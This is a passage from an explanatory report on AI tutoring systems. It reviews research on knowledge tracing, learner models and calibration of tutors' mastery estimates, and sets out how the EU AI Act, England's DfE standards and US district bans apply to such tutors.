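2. The knowledge tracer lowers its estimate for brackets from 0.60 to 0.24.
3. A rule written by the developer turns 0.24 into an instruction, such as "give a specific hint and stay on this topic".
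4. The language model receives the instruction, the exercise and the student's line, and writes the hint.
5. The student tries another line without help, and the software marks it.

Hooshyar and colleagues also describe a closer connection, in which developers convert the tracer's internal numbers into a form the language model can process alongside words. This might preserve more information, but it requires extra training and would make the tutor's decisions harder for a teacher to check.

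It would be risky for a developer to skip step 3, put "brackets: 0.24" in the prompt and trust the model to teach accordingly. Small models made little use of a diagnosis in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, and removing the list of skills hardly changed the replies in the one by Borchers and Shou.

Some evidence supports keeping the two jobs separate. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred students' misconceptions and adapted their teaching better than simple baselines, but worse than methods that modelled the misconceptions explicitly.

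### Labelling a conversation for a knowledge tracer

Knowledge tracing requires labels for which skill each question tests and whether the student got it right. Ordinary chats don't contain these labels. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) used GPT-4o to add them to maths conversations.

GPT-4o first summarised each turn of a conversation and marked the student's reply as right or wrong. In a separate pass, it chose the skills involved from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, narrowing from 11 broad areas to smaller groups and then to individual standards. The researchers trained several tracers on these labels to predict whether the student's next reply would be right.

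Their own tracer, LLMKT, is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the labelled conversations. It reads the conversation so far and estimates the student's mastery of each skill in the tutor's latest question. It then averages these estimates to predict the chance that the student will reply correctly.

In one conversation, a student had to find the point that divides a line segment in the ratio 3 to 1. LLMKT's estimates for the tutor's opening question averaged 0.53, and the student correctly worked out the length of the segment. The average fell to 0.33 for the next question, which asked how to use that length, and the student then divided it by 3 instead of 4. Scarlatos and colleagues think the estimate fell, despite the student's earlier correct answer, because the wording of the second question was harder.

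Averaging the skill estimates can make the prediction too high. If a question needs two skills and the estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction is 0.5, although a student who lacks either skill will probably fail. Scarlatos and colleagues also tried multiplying the estimates, which would give 0.09 in this example, but averaging predicted better overall.

| Tracer | AUC, 153 chats between students and Khanmigo | AUC, 2,823 chats with simulated students |
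|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| LLMKT | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The score of 0.66 is the better guide to real tutoring, because GPT-3.5 played the students in the larger collection. It is modest, but the ordinary tracers were close to chance on the same chats. They had only 623 labelled replies to learn from, across 164 skills. LLMKT could use what the words meant, so it needed fewer examples. The researchers did not test a language model with only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of LLMKT's gain came from its training.

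The labels were fairly accurate. In a sample of conversations that maths teachers checked, GPT-4o correctly judged 83% of the students' final replies, and the teachers correctly judged 86%. But over the full set of Khanmigo chats, GPT-4o correctly judged 76%. A tracer treats these labels as correct, so when GPT-4o marks a wrong answer as right, the tracer raises its estimate of what the student knows.

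This system is not yet ready for live tutoring. GPT-4o labelled each conversation using the full transcript, including replies that a live tutor would not have received yet. The data also don't show which conversations belong to the same student, so the tracer starts over with each one. Among the 15 most common skills in the Khanmigo chats, estimated mastery rose during conversations for five, fell for five and barely changed for five. These trends could reflect which students had long conversations as much as what students learned.

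*Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each question separately from the student's knowledge. In its example, a student whose knowledge is estimated at 0.64 fails when the difficulty of the question rises from 0.62 to 0.72. The knowledge estimate still goes up slightly, because a student can fail a harder question and still have learned something. A tutor could then set an easier question without assuming that the student knows less than before.

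### Adding teaching rules to a tracer

Neural-symbolic tracing combines a neural network with rules that people write. In their April 2026 paper, Hooshyar and colleagues added two main rules to a deep knowledge tracing network. Three wrong answers on the same skill or exercise count as evidence that the student has not mastered it, and two right answers in a row count as evidence that they have. The network also averages information from the student's earlier work on that skill or exercise.

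Training determines how much weight each rule gets, so the rules don't override the network, and a rule that predicts poorly should end up with little influence. Researchers can then trace a prediction back through the program to see how much each rule contributed.

The test used records from Opiq, a learning platform used in Estonian schools. The records covered about 21,000 maths exercises by 167 sixth-graders. The researchers compared the new tracer with an ordinary deep knowledge tracing network, testing the models on 30 students who were not in the training data. An answer counted as right unless its score was in the bottom quarter, so "right" often means only that the student did not do badly.

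| Training records used | Longest history per student | AUC, with rules | AUC, ordinary network | Low scores detected, with rules | Low scores detected, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 exercises | 0.80 | 0.73 | 18% | 47% |
| 10% | 475 exercises | 0.88 | 0.76 | 53% | 34% |
| All | 10 exercises | 0.86 | 0.75 | 63% | 45% |
| All | 475 exercises | 0.89 | 0.80 | 58% | 49% |

The higher AUCs are encouraging, especially because 10% of the training records probably means about ten students, which a single school could provide. But the first row contradicts the paper's statement that the new tracer did better on every main measure in all conditions. With few records and short histories, the new tracer detected only 18% of low scores, compared with 47% for the ordinary network. It ranked the answers better, but gave most of the low-scoring ones more than a 50% chance of success.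 A tutor using a 50% cut-off would have overestimated most of the students who needed help.

The rules also reduced the share of updates that went in the wrong direction, from 44–46% in the ordinary network to 36–41%.

Hooshyar and colleagues counted a skill as mastered after two right answers because many students in their data had short histories, though they cite research suggesting that students typically need about seven practice opportunities. In Tennessee, even three right answers in a row brought no clear gain a week later. A teacher can at least object to the rule because it is written down. Hooshyar and colleagues tested only the tracer's predictions, so their study can't show whether students would learn more with it.

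### Inquizzitor

Inquizzitor, the science tutor that Cohn and colleagues built for sixth-graders, uses GPT-4o to mark students' work and, in a different step, to talk to them. It has no separate knowledge tracer. GPT-4o bases its judgements on evidence that teachers and researchers defined in advance, an approach called evidence-centred design.

The designers first decided what students should know about rainfall and runoff, then what in an answer would show that they knew it, and finally which tasks would produce such answers. They refined the curriculum over five years with about 500 students. For each answer, GPT-4o had to quote the relevant part, match it to the marking scheme and give a score. The score and the reasons for it went into the prompt for the conversation.

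Cohn and colleagues also validated Inquizzitor's marking. They looked for patterns of error in 20 answers, changed the prompt for one of the three tasks, and tested the marking on 50 other answers per task. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements count more, Inquizzitor scored 0.96, 0.96 and 0.91 against the human marks. Two human markers scored 0.87, 0.94 and 0.91 against each other. Inquizzitor's marks matched the human marks exactly 72%, 78% and 86% of the time, so most disagreements must have been small.

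Accurate marking did not reliably lead to suitable help. Another model, o3, judged whether the tutor's opening guidance suited what the student had shown in the assessment:

| Task | Suited the student | Covered what the student had mastered | Did not fit the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall and runoff | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| Finding errors in a program | 66% | 14% | 20% |
| Comparing engineering designs | 62% | 33% | 5% |

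o3's judgements agreed closely with those of two of the researchers. Cohn and colleagues describe the tutor as effective on this measure, but more than a third of its opening guidance was unsuitable. In the engineering task, the main fault was explaining what students already understood, which is the opposite of teaching at too advanced a level. The tutor also often failed to suggest a clear next step.

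Students often tried to persuade Inquizzitor to change its scores, but it did so in about 1% of messages or fewer. However, it had no way to check whether a student who disputed a score was right, though the researchers plan to add one. They did not run a controlled trial, so Inquizzitor's effect on learning is unknown.

### Whether a hybrid tutor helps students learn more

In the five-month Python course in Taipei, students learned more from a hybrid tutor than from the same chatbot without a learner model. The learner model chose only the practice problems and didn't influence what the chatbot wrote (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*).

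A language model read the successive versions of each student's program and counted the meaningful attempts, ignoring changes to spelling or layout. An algorithm then used this count to weight a set of learner profiles, each with a starting level, a level the student would eventually reach, and a speed of learning. After every problem, it gave more weight to the profiles that had predicted the count well.

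Suppose there are just two profiles, equally likely at the start. With plausible values in the paper's formulas, a slower learner should need about 3.0 meaningful attempts at an easy problem, and a faster one about 1.5. The probability of the faster profile rises from 50% to 70% if the student needs only one attempt, and falls to 21% if the student needs four. The real algorithm used many profiles. It simulated the next ten problems and chose from four levels of difficulty, aiming to match the student's current skill.

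The profiles came from a pilot study in the summer before the course. A model trained on the pilot data used a survey to set each new student's starting probabilities, and later used the student's work in earlier parts of the course. The pilot was small, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they based many design decisions on intuition. Their experience suggests that a developer can start without a large archive of student records.

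The gain of 0.15 standard deviations on the closed-book exam is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students with prior Python experience gained almost nothing. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, mainly because it excludes those who dropped out or were suspected of cheating. The two groups lost similar shares of students, so the missing students probably don't explain the result.

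Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the teaching style in the chatbot's prompt and found no significant effect on exam results. Every version included instructions to withhold full answers and diagnose the student's difficulty, so those basic instructions may still matter. The result suggests that once a chatbot has sensible rules, choosing the right problems may help more than refining its style.

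The trial does not show whether students learn more when a learner model's estimate guides a chatbot's replies, which is the question most relevant to premature fading. No published trial appears to have tested this by comparing the same chatbot with and without the estimate. LLMKT and the neural-symbolic tracer have improved predictions, but neither has had a trial with real students.

### Logging predictions and outcomes

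A developer can check a tutor's judgements against students' results before relying on them. Before each attempt, the tutor should record the skill and its predicted chance of success, then record afterwards whether the student succeeded without help. Only attempts made without help can count, because if the tutor predicts failure, gives a hint and the student succeeds, the developer can't tell whether the prediction was wrong.

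It is safest to run the tutor in the background at first, where it makes predictions while a teacher or an existing system makes the decisions. Once the tutor makes the decisions, the developer should have students do some exercises without help, and retest a random sample of students on skills the tutor has marked as mastered. Otherwise, students who move on too early will produce no further evidence about the skill they lack.

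With the slip and guess rates in the bracket example, an estimate of 0.95 implies an 87% chance of success on the next exercise. If students who reach that threshold succeed only 70% of the time, the tutor is declaring mastery too easily.

A plain chatbot's stated predictions about students may not affect how it teaches, so the developer should also record its decisions, such as ending a topic or no longer giving hints, and check what students can do after each one.

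### A recalibration example

Suppose a tutor has made 200 predictions about brackets:

| Tutor's prediction | Attempts | Right answers | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 66 | 66% |
| 70% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The average prediction was 76% and students succeeded 50% of the time, so the calibration bias is +0.26. The simplest correction is to replace each prediction with the success rate in the last column, so that a prediction of 90% becomes 66%.

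If the tutor stops giving hints when a prediction reaches 85%, then before the correction it would have stopped for all 100 attempts in the first row, and students would have failed 34 of them. After the correction, none of those predictions reaches 85%, so the tutor keeps giving hints.

The developer should test the correction on different students, because it is certain to fit the records it came from. The last row has only 40 attempts, so the true success rate there could be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, and the range is wider if a few students made most of the attempts. The developer should also repeat the check whenever the underlying language model changes.

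A correction based on an average can be unfair to some students. Suppose that, of the 100 attempts in the first row, fluent speakers of the school's language made 60 and got 36 right (60%), while students still learning the language made 40 and got 30 right (75%). Replacing 90% with 66% would still overestimate the fluent speakers by six points but underestimate the language learners by nine. Giving each group its own correction would fit the averages better, but it would mean judging students by their background. Finding the cause would be better. If the tutor misreads answers written in weak English, for instance, algebra software could mark the equations instead.

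GPT-4.1's predictions in the chemistry study barely separated right steps from wrong ones. Recalibrating predictions like these would not fix that, because nearly all of them would end up close to the average success rate of 36%.

### Testing learning without the tutor

Well-calibrated predictions don't guarantee good teaching, so the last step is a trial. The developer randomly gives some students the tutor with the recalibrated estimates and others the same chatbot and materials without them. A week or more later, all the students take a test of familiar and new exercises without AI. The developer should compare results for different groups of students as well as overall, since a tutor can raise the average while setting weaker students back.

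By a standard calculation, such a trial needs about 1,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the size of the gain in Taipei. Adjusting for students' earlier results can reduce that number. A school with 200 students could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so schools that use the same tutor would do better to run the trial together.

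## High-risk use: what rules require before deployment

A company can sell an AI tutor to schools without checking the tutor's estimates of students, unless a law or a buyer requires the check. In the European Union, the strictest requirements apply only to systems classified as "high-risk" under the AI Act.

People sometimes say that the Act makes all AI in schools high-risk, but this is wrong. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has four entries for education. The amended text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, covers systems intended for:

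- deciding who gets into a school, college or training institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process"
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to enter
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

A chatbot that explains photosynthesis does none of these things. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so the same language model can be high-risk in one product and not in another.

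Some systems with a listed use, such as a program that only averages a student's marks, are exempt because they pose no significant risk. A tutor with a learner model would probably not qualify, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, and estimating a student's mastery seems to fit that definition. Having a teacher approve the results doesn't change the classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

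### Whether setting the next exercise counts

A tutor that estimates a student's mastery of brackets and then picks the next equation seems to fit the second entry exactly, because it evaluates what the student has learned and uses the result to steer the learning.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) define the entry more narrowly, limiting it to summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a course. They exclude formative evaluation, which helps students improve as they go along. The draft lists intelligent tutoring systems and adaptive systems that adjust difficulty among those that "should not be classified as high-risk".

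This reading fits the purpose of the list, which is to catch systems that can change the course of someone's life. One badly chosen exercise rarely does that. But Annex III itself doesn't distinguish between summative and formative evaluation. The draft guidelines also count finding gaps in mastery and automatically recommending easier or more advanced material as uses of an evaluation, yet they exclude tutors that do much the same. The Commission seems to reason that a final assessment can also steer a student's learning, so the wording about steering still has meaning under its reading. A court could disagree, since the guidelines are not law.

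The entry on levels of education creates another difficult boundary. The draft applies it to systems that determine which course or training module a student should follow next. The same mastery estimate can therefore have a different legal status depending on what happens next:

| What follows from an estimate of 0.98 for brackets | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| The tutor sets a harder equation | Not high-risk |
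| The tutor moves the student to the next module | Unclear |
| The tutor's report helps the teacher decide a grade | High-risk |
| The school places the student in an advanced course | High-risk |

The Commission includes placement because a badly designed system could misclassify students and harm their opportunities. This is the closest the draft comes to addressing the worry about overestimating learners.

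The Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared only in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. National authorities will probably start from the Commission's interpretation, so a company that departs from it will need to document good reasons.

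### Who is responsible in three cases

The Act gives most duties to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. It gives fewer to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

**A student uses a general chatbot at home.** This use is not high-risk, because the draft excludes tools that students choose for informal learning, unless using them leads to a recognised credential. The student has no duties, because the Act doesn't treat private users as deployers. The chatbot's maker has some duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, but none concerns whether it teaches well.

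A school that offers a chatbot to explain topics on request is a deployer under the EU AI Act, but explaining is not a listed high-risk use. If the school has the chatbot mark tests that count towards a grade, the use becomes high-risk. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, so the school could become responsible for testing a model it didn't build.

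The chatbot's maker may also be responsible. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that a company that markets a general-purpose system for high-risk uses may not be able to avoid high-risk classification just by excluding those uses in its terms of service. The firm's examples include recruitment and legal research, but the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot advertised for marking exams.

If a tutor's estimate of mastery is used only to set the next exercise, the company providing the tutor has no high-risk duties under the draft. It apparently doesn't have to record why it considers the tutor low-risk either, because that duty covers only systems with a listed use. If the estimate also affects grades or placement, the company must meet the full requirements for providers, and the school must follow the instructions, monitor the system and have competent staff oversee it.

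### What the duties would demand of a miscalibrated tutor

Suppose a school uses a tutor to place 13-year-olds in maths courses, and the tutor's learner model overestimates them as much as GPT-4.1 overestimated students in the chemistry study.

| Subject | Duty under the Act | Consequence for this tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10) | The provider must test on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended users | Records of ten chemistry students at university would not be enough |
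| Accuracy (Article 15) | The system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and its instructions must state how accurate it is | The provider would have to publish a figure and defend it |
| Testing (Article 9) | The provider must test before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | The provider would have to decide beforehand how much error to accept |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | People must be able to understand the system's limits and override it | A teacher could reject a placement |

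These duties could expose the bias, but they may not, because the Act doesn't specify a measure of accuracy. A provider could report AUC, which doesn't reveal overestimation. There is a strong argument that overestimation is a foreseeable risk and that the provider should have tested for it, but an authority or someone else would have to raise it. In education, providers also assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to examine the figures before a sale.

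Human oversight is unlikely to fill the gap. Teachers sent most AI-drafted feedback unchanged in the study by Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues. A teacher who sees only the word "mastered", with no record of how often that judgement is right, has little reason to override it.

### The new timetable

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says it aims to simplify the law and reduce the regulatory burden. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* explains that the Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, even a tutor that decides which course a student enters does not have to meet those duties. Schools that want the evidence sooner can require it in their contracts.

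The Omnibus also made it easier to check for bias. It added a provision that allows companies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, for this purpose. For example, a provider could use such data to find out whether a tutor's estimates are less accurate for disabled students.

### England's product standards

England has no equivalent category for AI tutors. Its product safety standards for generative AI are guidance, and they apply to chatbots that only explain material as well as to tutors that track a student's mastery. The Department for Education first published them in January 2025 and added a section on cognitive development in January 2026.

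The Department for Education expects a product to give hints before solutions and to ask students for a first step or their current understanding before it explains anything. The product should detect when students hand over their thinking, for instance by pasting text into an answer box or asking the product to complete the work. It should then tell teachers how often students ask for this kind of help and how often they receive it. The Department also expects developers to publish a plan for the product's effect on child development, with hypotheses, outcome measures and review dates.

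These rules address excessive help, which the evidence suggests is the greater risk with a plain chatbot. They offer little protection against the opposite error, since a tutor could stop helping a struggling student too early and still comply with the rules on hints and solutions. Under the standards, products also should not give complete worked examples by default, except in specific cases such as reviewing prior knowledge. That is a questionable default for beginners, who tend to learn more with a lot of support.

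None of the standards asks whether a tutor's estimates match what students can do. Three of them come close:

- Suppliers should have robust and transparent evidence for their claims. This would cover an advertisement that a tutor "knows when your child is ready to move on", but a company can avoid the duty by not making the claim.
- Developers should test products with a diverse and realistic range of users. They could do this and measure only whether students find the tutor easy to use.
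- The product should consistently perform as intended. A tutor can be consistent and still overestimate students.

The department now plans to certify products. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the government would run the scheme itself and could make participation compulsory if too few companies join. *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (Tes, 2026) reports that the proposals cover AI tutoring tools and would require companies to minimise the risk of developmental harm. The value of a certificate would depend on who does the testing. The EDDS Institute told the UK Parliament that existing certification schemes rely heavily on suppliers' own documents, with little independent checking of how systems behave.

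### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest US school districts chose a simpler rule. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

Banning AI tutors protects students from bad ones at school without anyone having to measure how bad they are. But a ban also keeps out good tutors and gives companies no standard to meet to be allowed back in. Students can still use chatbots at home on their own accounts, where the school is unlikely to see how much help they get.

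### The legal weight of calibration evidence

None of the EU Act, the English standards or the two American bans explicitly requires a company to show that its tutor's estimates match students' results. The Act comes closest, but only for high-risk systems and only if its requirement for "accuracy" includes calibration.

Researchers' evidence could still change the law. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to Annex III if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as those already listed. It must consider whether a use has already caused harm, whether age makes the people affected vulnerable, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. A study showing that a tutor overestimates students would make a weak case on its own, because a teacher can correct a wrong estimate. A trial showing that such estimates delayed students' learning by months would make a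 much stronger case, but nobody has published one.

### The case against requiring it

A large company can afford testing more easily than a small one with a better tutor. Checking calibration costs less than running a trial, but a developer would need student records for each main subject and age group.

The English standards also require developers to get permission before using students' original work to improve a product. For children, that permission must come from a parent or guardian. Records of right and wrong answers raise fewer copyright problems, but if they can be linked to a student, they are still personal data and privacy rules apply.

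Delay is a more serious objection. Developers replace their language models every few months, and a new model can invalidate an old calibration check. If approval took a year, schools would be using outdated models while students used the latest ones at home. Developers could reduce the delay by testing each new model on the same set of student records, though this would test only the model's predictions, not how students respond to its teaching.

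The strongest objection is that a rule for school products wouldn't cover the chatbot accounts students open themselves. If the rule made guarded tutors scarce or expensive, more students might turn to plain chatbots like the one that set students back in the Turkish trial. A strict rule could then do more harm than the miscalibration it was meant to prevent.

These objections are persuasive against requiring calibration evidence from every chatbot a school offers. A chatbot that only explains on request may never act on an estimate of the student, so checking its predictions could cost a lot without protecting anyone. The objections are weaker when a product uses its estimates to end help, choose a student's course or influence a grade. Such a product already has to record its estimates to work, and its developer can retest a sample of the students it has marked as ready. The draft guidelines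 would classify choosing courses and influencing grades as high-risk uses, but they would not cover a tutor that wrongly ends help during ordinary practice.
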